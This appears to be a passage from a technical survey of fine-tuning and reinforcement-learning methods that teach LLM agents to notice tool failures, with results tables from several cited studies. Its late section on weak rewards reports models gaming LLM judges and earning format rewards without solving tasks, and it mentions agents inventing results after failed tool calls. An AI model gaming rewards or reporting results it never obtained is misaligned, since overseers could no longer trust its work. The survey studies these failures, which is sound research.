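where d(s) is how often the state appears in the demonstrations. For a retreating state, d(s) is zero, so there is no update. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to go forward with a probability approaching 100%, while its behaviour when retreating remains exactly as it was before fine-tuning.

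Suppose L is 5 and the model has just retreated across one stage of a wrong branch. One edge leads further back and five lead toward the dead end, so it keeps retreating with probability 1/6. If it turns around, its training makes it go all the way to the dead end again. The expected search time grows in proportion to WLᴷ.

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for reaching the target and penalises long routes. The model's own attempts include wrong branches, so it receives updates in retreating states and learns to keep retreating until it reaches the fork. Its search time grows in proportion to WK. In a simulation with W and K at 15 and L at 5, the expected time approached 900 steps. For the SFT model, WLᴷ would be about 460 billion, though the theorem gives a growth rate, not an exact step count.

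Wei and Kim also prove that SFT can teach backtracking. If the demonstrations are search records from the model trained with reinforcement learning, including its wrong turns and backtracking, the SFT model's search time also grows in proportion to WK. The loss function is the same, and only the states in the data have changed.

The theorem is therefore about which states the training data covers, not about averaging. The data contains no demonstrated actions for the retreating states, so the first SFT model has nothing to average there. The model also has a separate set of scores for every state, so training on forward states cannot change its behaviour in retreating ones. Reversing the KL divergence while training on the same forward-only states would also leave the retreating states without an update.

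A real language model shares parameters between states, so training on successful runs can change what it does after a failure. It might apply a general habit of checking results, or it might learn to continue despite the failure, and the theorem does not determine which. The model in the theorem also does not use the target named in the prompt, so it has to search the branches by trial and error even after reinforcement learning.

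A separate program can reduce the SFT model's search time without further training. If the program prevents the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, search time grows in proportion to WKL instead of WLᴷ. An agent's program could similarly block a repeated call to a retired tool, but the model would still have to choose a suitable replacement.

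## Training methods that tie outputs back to the task state

If an agent ignores failures because its demonstrations contain none, the most direct remedy is to add failures to the demonstrations. Other methods train the agent on critiques of its own mistakes, reward it for judging or predicting what an action does, or have a stronger model score every token it writes.

### Demonstrations that contain errors

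Lv and colleagues call their version Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning. It edits successful runs so that something goes wrong partway through, then adds the response the agent should give. The training set is

D = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α G(D_clean)

where D_clean is the set of clean demonstrations, G makes the edits and α is the proportion of edited runs, normally 0.3.

Some edits change the environment's feedback. An action a and its observation o become

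(a, o) → (a, o_change, a′, o)

where o_change might be an error that names a replacement tool, and a′ is the corrected call. In the map example, the agent in the edited run would call the retired search, read the error and call the replacement. Other edits insert a fatal error that no tool can get around and end the run with a refusal. The rest rename tools and reword their descriptions, so that the agent can't rely on a memorised name.

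Training still uses the maximum-likelihood loss of ordinary SFT, and only the data have changed. If the edits made 20% of searches fail, a model that ignored the search result would have an average of about 0.5 nats more loss on each reply that has to record it, whereas ignoring the result on clean runs adds no loss.

The table shows results after 800 training steps. The first three columns give the change in accuracy, most likely as a percentage of accuracy in the closed environment.

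| Training data | Semantic Trap | Tool Redirection | Logic Inversion | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With changed feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With renamed tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of edit mainly fixed the failure it resembled. Changing the feedback nearly removed the loss on Tool Redirection but left refusals at 1.7%, so learning to follow corrections didn't teach the agent when to stop. Fatal-error edits restored refusals but helped little with the other failures. Renaming tools helped with both the Semantic Trap and Logic Inversion, which require the agent to read the tool descriptions. The paper gives inconsistent clean-run figures for Tool Redirection and Logic Inversion,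 so the size of the improvements on them is uncertain.

After 200 steps, the scores with all three edits were +28.6, +26.5 and +22.7. An agent is unlikely to do better with a trap than without one, so Lv and colleagues are probably comparing the new agent's accuracy with the ordinary SFT agent's closed-environment accuracy at the same stage. If so, the new agent answered about 84% of the Semantic Trap questions correctly after 200 steps and 79% after 800, compared with 21% and 41% for the ordinary SFT agent.

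Lv and colleagues generated the edits without using the specific variations in the test set. But the edits include tool redirections and fatal errors, and two of the four tests measure responses to those events. None of the four covers empty results or vague errors, which had also caused trouble for the original agents. Engländer and colleagues also put surprises into demonstrations, but their agents still ignored solutions left in the environment. Lv and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that SFT can teach an agent to respond to kinds of failure it has seen, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

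### Critiques of the agent's own mistakes

Someone has to think of the errors to insert. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, take them from the agent itself. The agent, called the student, attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model then reviews every turn, with access to the reference solution and the grading criteria. For each wrong turn, it writes a critique of the mistake and the action the student should have taken. The resulting training example keeps the mistake in the history:

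input = history, wrong action, a fixed message saying the action was wrong

target = critique, corrected action

For turns the student got right, the target is its own action, with a tenth of the weight. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss. After training, the agent works alone, without interruptions or requests for critiques.

The table shows success rates for three of the four students. The customer-service tasks come from τ²-Bench, where the agent must follow an airline's or shop's policy while talking to a simulated user, and the shopping tasks come from WebShop.

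| Student and task | Before training | Corrected actions | Critiques | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, service | 24.5% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, service | 47.8% | 52.1% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, service | 65.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, shopping | 43.1% | 54.6% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, shopping | 24.3% | 31.6% | 54.8% | 58.9% |
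| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 53.1% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 61.0% |

Training on both the critique and the correction beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of student and task, by 8.4 points on average. Keeping the mistake in the history explains little of this gain, because students trained with the mistake but without the critique mostly did about as well as those trained on corrected actions alone. The expert was Gemma 4 31B, so in the third and last rows the model learned from critiques of its own work, and the gains there were small.

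Zeng and colleagues do not establish why critiques help. One possible reason is that a critique such as "the search failed, so there are no coordinates to pass on" has many tokens that depend on the state, while the 40-token reply in the earlier example had only one. Ignoring the state would therefore raise the loss much more for the critique. But a critique may also mention the right action in passing, so even the students trained only on critiques may have learned some corrections.

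The expert's extra information mattered more than its instructions. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the reference solution and grading criteria from the expert, success on the service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller students. Both smaller Gemma models then did worse than they had with corrected actions from an informed expert. But using an informed expert carries the risk Weihs and colleagues identified, because a critique based on facts the student cannot see would teach it to guess. Zeng and colleagues measured task success, which doesn't show how often this happened.

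Training the three smaller students on the expert's complete runs cut their success in the shop to between 15% and 19%, although the expert itself succeeded 53% of the time. The students kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. They had copied the expert's searching but not the conditions under which it stopped and bought something. On the service tasks, training on expert runs worked slightly better than training on critiques for two of the students.

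Training on critiques first also helped one student model in reinforcement learning. After 300 steps of GRPO, the Nemotron agent first trained on critiques scored about 5 points higher on new service tasks than the same model started from scratch or from expert runs. Starting from expert runs led to higher reward during training than starting from scratch, but did not improve results on new tasks.

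### Rewards for choosing the better action

A model trained on written critiques could learn to imitate their style without learning the judgement behind them. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards correct judgements and lets the model produce its own reasoning. At each step of a successful expert run, the method samples an alternative action from the untrained model and discards it if it matches the expert's. The model then sees both actions in random order, reasons about them and picks one. It earns 1 for picking the expert's action and loses 0.5 if the answer lacks the required format. GRPO makes reasoning that led to correct picks more likely.

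This teaches the model to choose between actions it is given, so a second stage teaches it to propose its own. The second stage can be ordinary SFT or reinforcement learning that rewards matching the expert's action. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. ScienceWorld consists of simple text-based science experiments. Its column shows how often the model predicted the expert's next action, not how often it completed a task.

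| Training | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.8% | 28.0% | 42.8% |
| SFT with written reflections | 85.8% | 31.0% | 45.6% |
| Choosing actions, then SFT | 87.3% | 31.6% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.3% | 29.4% | 43.0% |
| Choosing actions, then reinforcement learning | 88.1% | 33.8% | 50.3% |

The second row shows Early Experience, an earlier method in which a model writes a comparison of the outcomes of two actions and is then trained on that text with SFT. Rewarding the model's choice did better on every test, though by only 0.6 points on WebShop.

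The evidence that this training helps an agent notice failures consists of two transcripts from ALFWorld, where a failed action returns "Nothing happens." The SFT agent repeated one failed action for more than 30 steps. The agent given this training failed several times to put a clean spoon on a dining table, then worked out that it was still at the sink and walked to the table. The transcripts come from different tasks and do not show how often either agent recovers. Chen and Chen's strongest agent also did well in ALFWorld while hardly responding to this message, so a state-swap test on Liu and colleagues' agents would be more informative than their success rates.

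The reward treats the expert's action as better than the model's alternative. If the expert called the replacement tool and the model proposed asking the user, training would count the model's proposal as a mistake, even though both repairs are good.

### Rewards for predicting what happens next

SFT on agent runs usually leaves tool results out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains the model to make these predictions. The agent first acts in its environment, and the researchers record each history, action and resulting observation. Given a history and an action, the model then reasons about what will happen and writes a predicted observation. A separate embedding model converts the prediction and the real observation into vectors that represent their meaning, and the reward is 1 if the vectors are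 close enough and 0 otherwise.

The method needs no expert and no score for completing tasks. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6% and Qwen3-8B's on τ²-Bench from 31.9% to 38.8%. Further reinforcement learning on task success raised these rates to 87.9% and 43.7%, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% without the prediction stage. The share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench, such as calls to tools that did not exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

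In a control experiment, the researchers used the same data but rewarded only the format of the prediction. Success on ALFWorld rose to just 15.1%, so most of the gain came from learning what actions do.

After SFT on the same observations, the ALFWorld agent succeeded only 2.8% of the time, far below its starting point. The researchers blame the SFT loss for rewarding exact wording over meaning. However, the SFT version also had to write the observation without reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loss. A reward based on similar meaning may also miss important errors, because two long observations can be similar overall but differ in the one word that decides the next action.

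A model can also write predictions that have little to do with what follows. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write a short forecast before each action. They found that SFT and reinforcement learning alone taught the agents the format of a forecast but not how to make an accurate one. They call this the format-capability gap. On search questions, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 37.4 after SFT with forecasts, slightly below the 38.2 it reached without them.

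Their remedy begins before fine-tuning, with training on a large set of agent runs that contain summaries of what actually happened next. After this stage, the same SFT with forecasts scored 41.8, compared with 39.9 without them. Reinforcement learning then rewards each forecast for naming keywords that later appear in the run, and for a realistic estimate q of the chance of success:

calibration reward = I − (q − I)²

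where I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that is 90% confident earns 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. If it is wrong but was only 20% confident, it earns −0.04. With these rewards the average rose to 50.6, against 49.1 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The keyword reward ties a forecast to real events, although an agent might satisfy it by predicting only the obvious.

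### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation gives the model a score for every token, whereas rewards for a choice, a prediction or a finished task give it one score for the whole response. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), published by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service, describes the procedure in four steps.

1. The student writes a response, and the program records the probability it gave to each token.
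2. The teacher reads the student's response and reports the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. It does not write anything, so this takes a single pass through the model.
3. The program calculates a reward for each token, log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more probable and tokens with negative rewards less probable.

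Suppose the coordinate search has failed and the student begins its reply with "Coordinates", a word it gave a probability of 70%. If the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.1%, the reward for it is log(0.001 / 0.7), or about −6.6, which penalizes the specific word that went wrong. When the student's probabilities match the teacher's, every reward is zero, so the student can keep both repairs if the teacher uses both.

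The program counts only each token's immediate reward, not its effect on later tokens. In one of the company's examples, the student had to work out how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan, and it treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the phrases that led to this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. An agent that has written "Coordinates retrieved" could likewise use invented coordinates with little further penalty, so the correction has to come from penalizing the first false statement.

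On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 60% after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, using 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation.

A second experiment is more relevant to agents that lose an ability during fine-tuning. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, while its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The researchers then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on chat prompts unrelated to the documents. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41%.

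The same approach might help the OpenAgent models, whose starting version followed corrections that the fine-tuned version ignored. The starting version could serve as the teacher, as long as the training also included tool failures. Thinking Machines tested the approach only on mathematics, knowledge and chat, so its results do not show whether this would work.

### Models that advise other agents

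An ungrounded instruction can do more damage when another agent acts on it, particularly if that agent doesn't check it. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye et al., 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter critic to advise an actor of the same size. At each step, the actor proposes five actions. The critic assesses whether each action helps with the task, is allowed and is efficient, then grades it and suggests a revision. The actor reads these critiques and chooses what to do.

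Yang and colleagues trained the critic with SFT on critiques that GPT-4 wrote with access to an expert's run. They kept only critiques from runs in which the actor went on to succeed. This filter removes advice that led to failure, but it can keep bad advice that the actor ignored or recovered from.

They tested the critic with an untrained actor and with one fine-tuned on expert runs. The table gives average scores across WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game.

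| Source of advice | Untrained actor | Fine-tuned actor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The actor itself | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The critic helped both actors, but self-critique made both worse. Critiques from GPT-4o, a much larger model, also cut the fine-tuned actor's WebShop score from 76.1 to 55.7. GPT-4o presumably wrote clear, usable sentences, so poor wording is unlikely to explain the drop.

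Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the actor worse at using critiques. The averages alone don't establish this, because the fine-tuned actor started at 51.7 and so had less room to improve. The ScienceWorld scores are stronger evidence, because with the trained critic the untrained actor scored 68.5 and the fine-tuned one only 55.9. SFT had a similar effect on corrections in OpenAgent.

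To fix this, Yang and colleagues used SFT again to train the actor on its own successful responses to critiques. The average score reached 74.2 after three rounds. Without the examples of responding to critiques, the score after the first round was 50.4 instead of 68.5.

All of these tests judge the critic by how well the actor does, which is a better measure than how well the critique is worded, but they don't test grounding directly. A critic could raise scores by giving advice that suits most WebShop tasks, such as choosing the size before buying, whether or not the actor has already done so. A direct test would change the task state and check whether the critique changes.

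*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring grounding. Its system, HiSentinel, is a small model that reviews each of a coding agent's actions before it runs. HiSentinel can allow the action, block it and suggest a correction, or pause and ask the user a question. Training has two parts because deciding when to intervene and writing useful feedback are different skills.

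To train the sentinel's decision, the researchers used 6,923 points from recorded coding runs. GPT-5.5 labelled them with access to what happened next, and human reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed. A large teacher model was also given the outcome, while the sentinel was given only the information available at that point in the run. The sentinel learned from the labels, and also from the teacher's probabilities where access to the outcome had raised the teacher's probability for the correct answer. This filter reduces the risk that the sentinel learns to imitate judgements that hindsight didn't improve, but it can't supply evidence missing from the sentinel's input.

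The researchers first trained the sentinel to give feedback using SFT on 1,345 written examples. They then trained it on 800 pairs of better and worse feedback using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the SFT model. They report how much of the feedback passed a groundedness check and how much passed an actionability check.

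| Training for feedback | Grounded | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| SFT, then preference optimisation | 76.8% | 73.5% |

Preference optimisation improved both actionability and groundedness, but nearly a quarter of the feedback still failed the groundedness check. The two totals are separate, so the share of feedback that was both actionable and ungrounded could be anywhere from 0% to 23.2%. Both totals also come from judging the feedback as written, not from testing whether it changes when the task state does.

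HiSentinel helped the agents it supervised. With its 1.7-billion-parameter version, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder fixed 22 of 50 software problems, up from 15 without it. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of its 242 interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. They used only what was known before each intervention, so that a lucky outcome could not make bad advice look good. A competing method used an untrained model of the same size to give corrective advice every five steps. Only 3 of its 284 interventions were beneficial, and the agent fixed 10 problems, five fewer than it had alone.

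Fifty problems is a small test. When the researchers reused stored calculations to save time, rounding differences changed a few of the sentinel's decisions, and the total fell from 22 to 18. We should therefore be careful with the paper's comparison to a sentinel trained without the teacher's hindsight, which fixed 17. The counts of beneficial and harmful interventions are more convincing because the gap between the two methods is large.

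### What reinforcement learning cannot find

GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, because it scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight attempts fail and earn the same reward, each reward's difference from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. A model that succeeds 13% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 0.8% chance.

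On-policy distillation has a similar limit, because the teacher can score only what the student writes. Thinking Machines therefore starts with SFT. Its forward KL objective heavily penalizes missing a demonstrated response, so it can make an unfamiliar token or tool call more probable even if the student never produces it. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based on experiments with small numbers of GPUs, Verma (2026) also advises getting SFT right before moving on to reinforcement learning.

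SFT is not always necessary. In OpenAgent, GRPO worked well without it on a model that could already follow instructions and call tools. Skipping SFT is riskier when the model often acts invalidly at the start. In the next-observation experiments, 43.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid. Training normally used a filter that removed most of the easily predicted examples. Without this filter, the invalid actions dominated the reward, and success fell from 13.0% before training to 2.9% after it. With scripted runs that contained no invalid actions, removing the filter no longer caused a large drop, so in this case better data prevented the failure without SFT.

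### Answers that satisfy a weak reward

A poor reward can harm training as much as a poor starting point. The same study also tested a 235-billion-parameter language model in place of the embedding model to judge how well each prediction matched the real observation. Success on ALFWorld was 32.6% with embeddings, 14.5% when the judge answered yes or no, and 3.6% when it gave scores between 0 and 1. The judge sometimes rewarded responses that exploited its weaknesses instead of predicting the observation. Qwen3-8B was less vulnerable on τ²-Bench, but with either type of judge score it ended within two points of where it had started.

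Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a reward has several parts, such as correctness, format and tool use, a model may earn the easy parts without solving the task. Verma's remedy is to make the reward depend on a correct answer.

Thinking Machines calls the reward in on-policy distillation "unhackable", in the sense that a high score always means the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. This prevents the student from exploiting a judge's mistakes, but the student can still learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher treats error messages as confirmation, the student gets a high score for doing the same.

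A correct-answer reward fails too if every training task has an answer, as in OpenAgent, where refusing never paid better than guessing. Suppose training also included impossible tasks and counted a refusal as correct on those. Let u be the probability that the task is impossible and c the probability that a guess is right. With OpenAgent's weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format, the expected rewards would be

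refusal = 0.2 + 0.8u

guess = 0.2 + 0.8c

The agent would then do best to refuse whenever the task is more likely to be impossible than its guess is to be right. It would have to use the error message to judge which is more likely.
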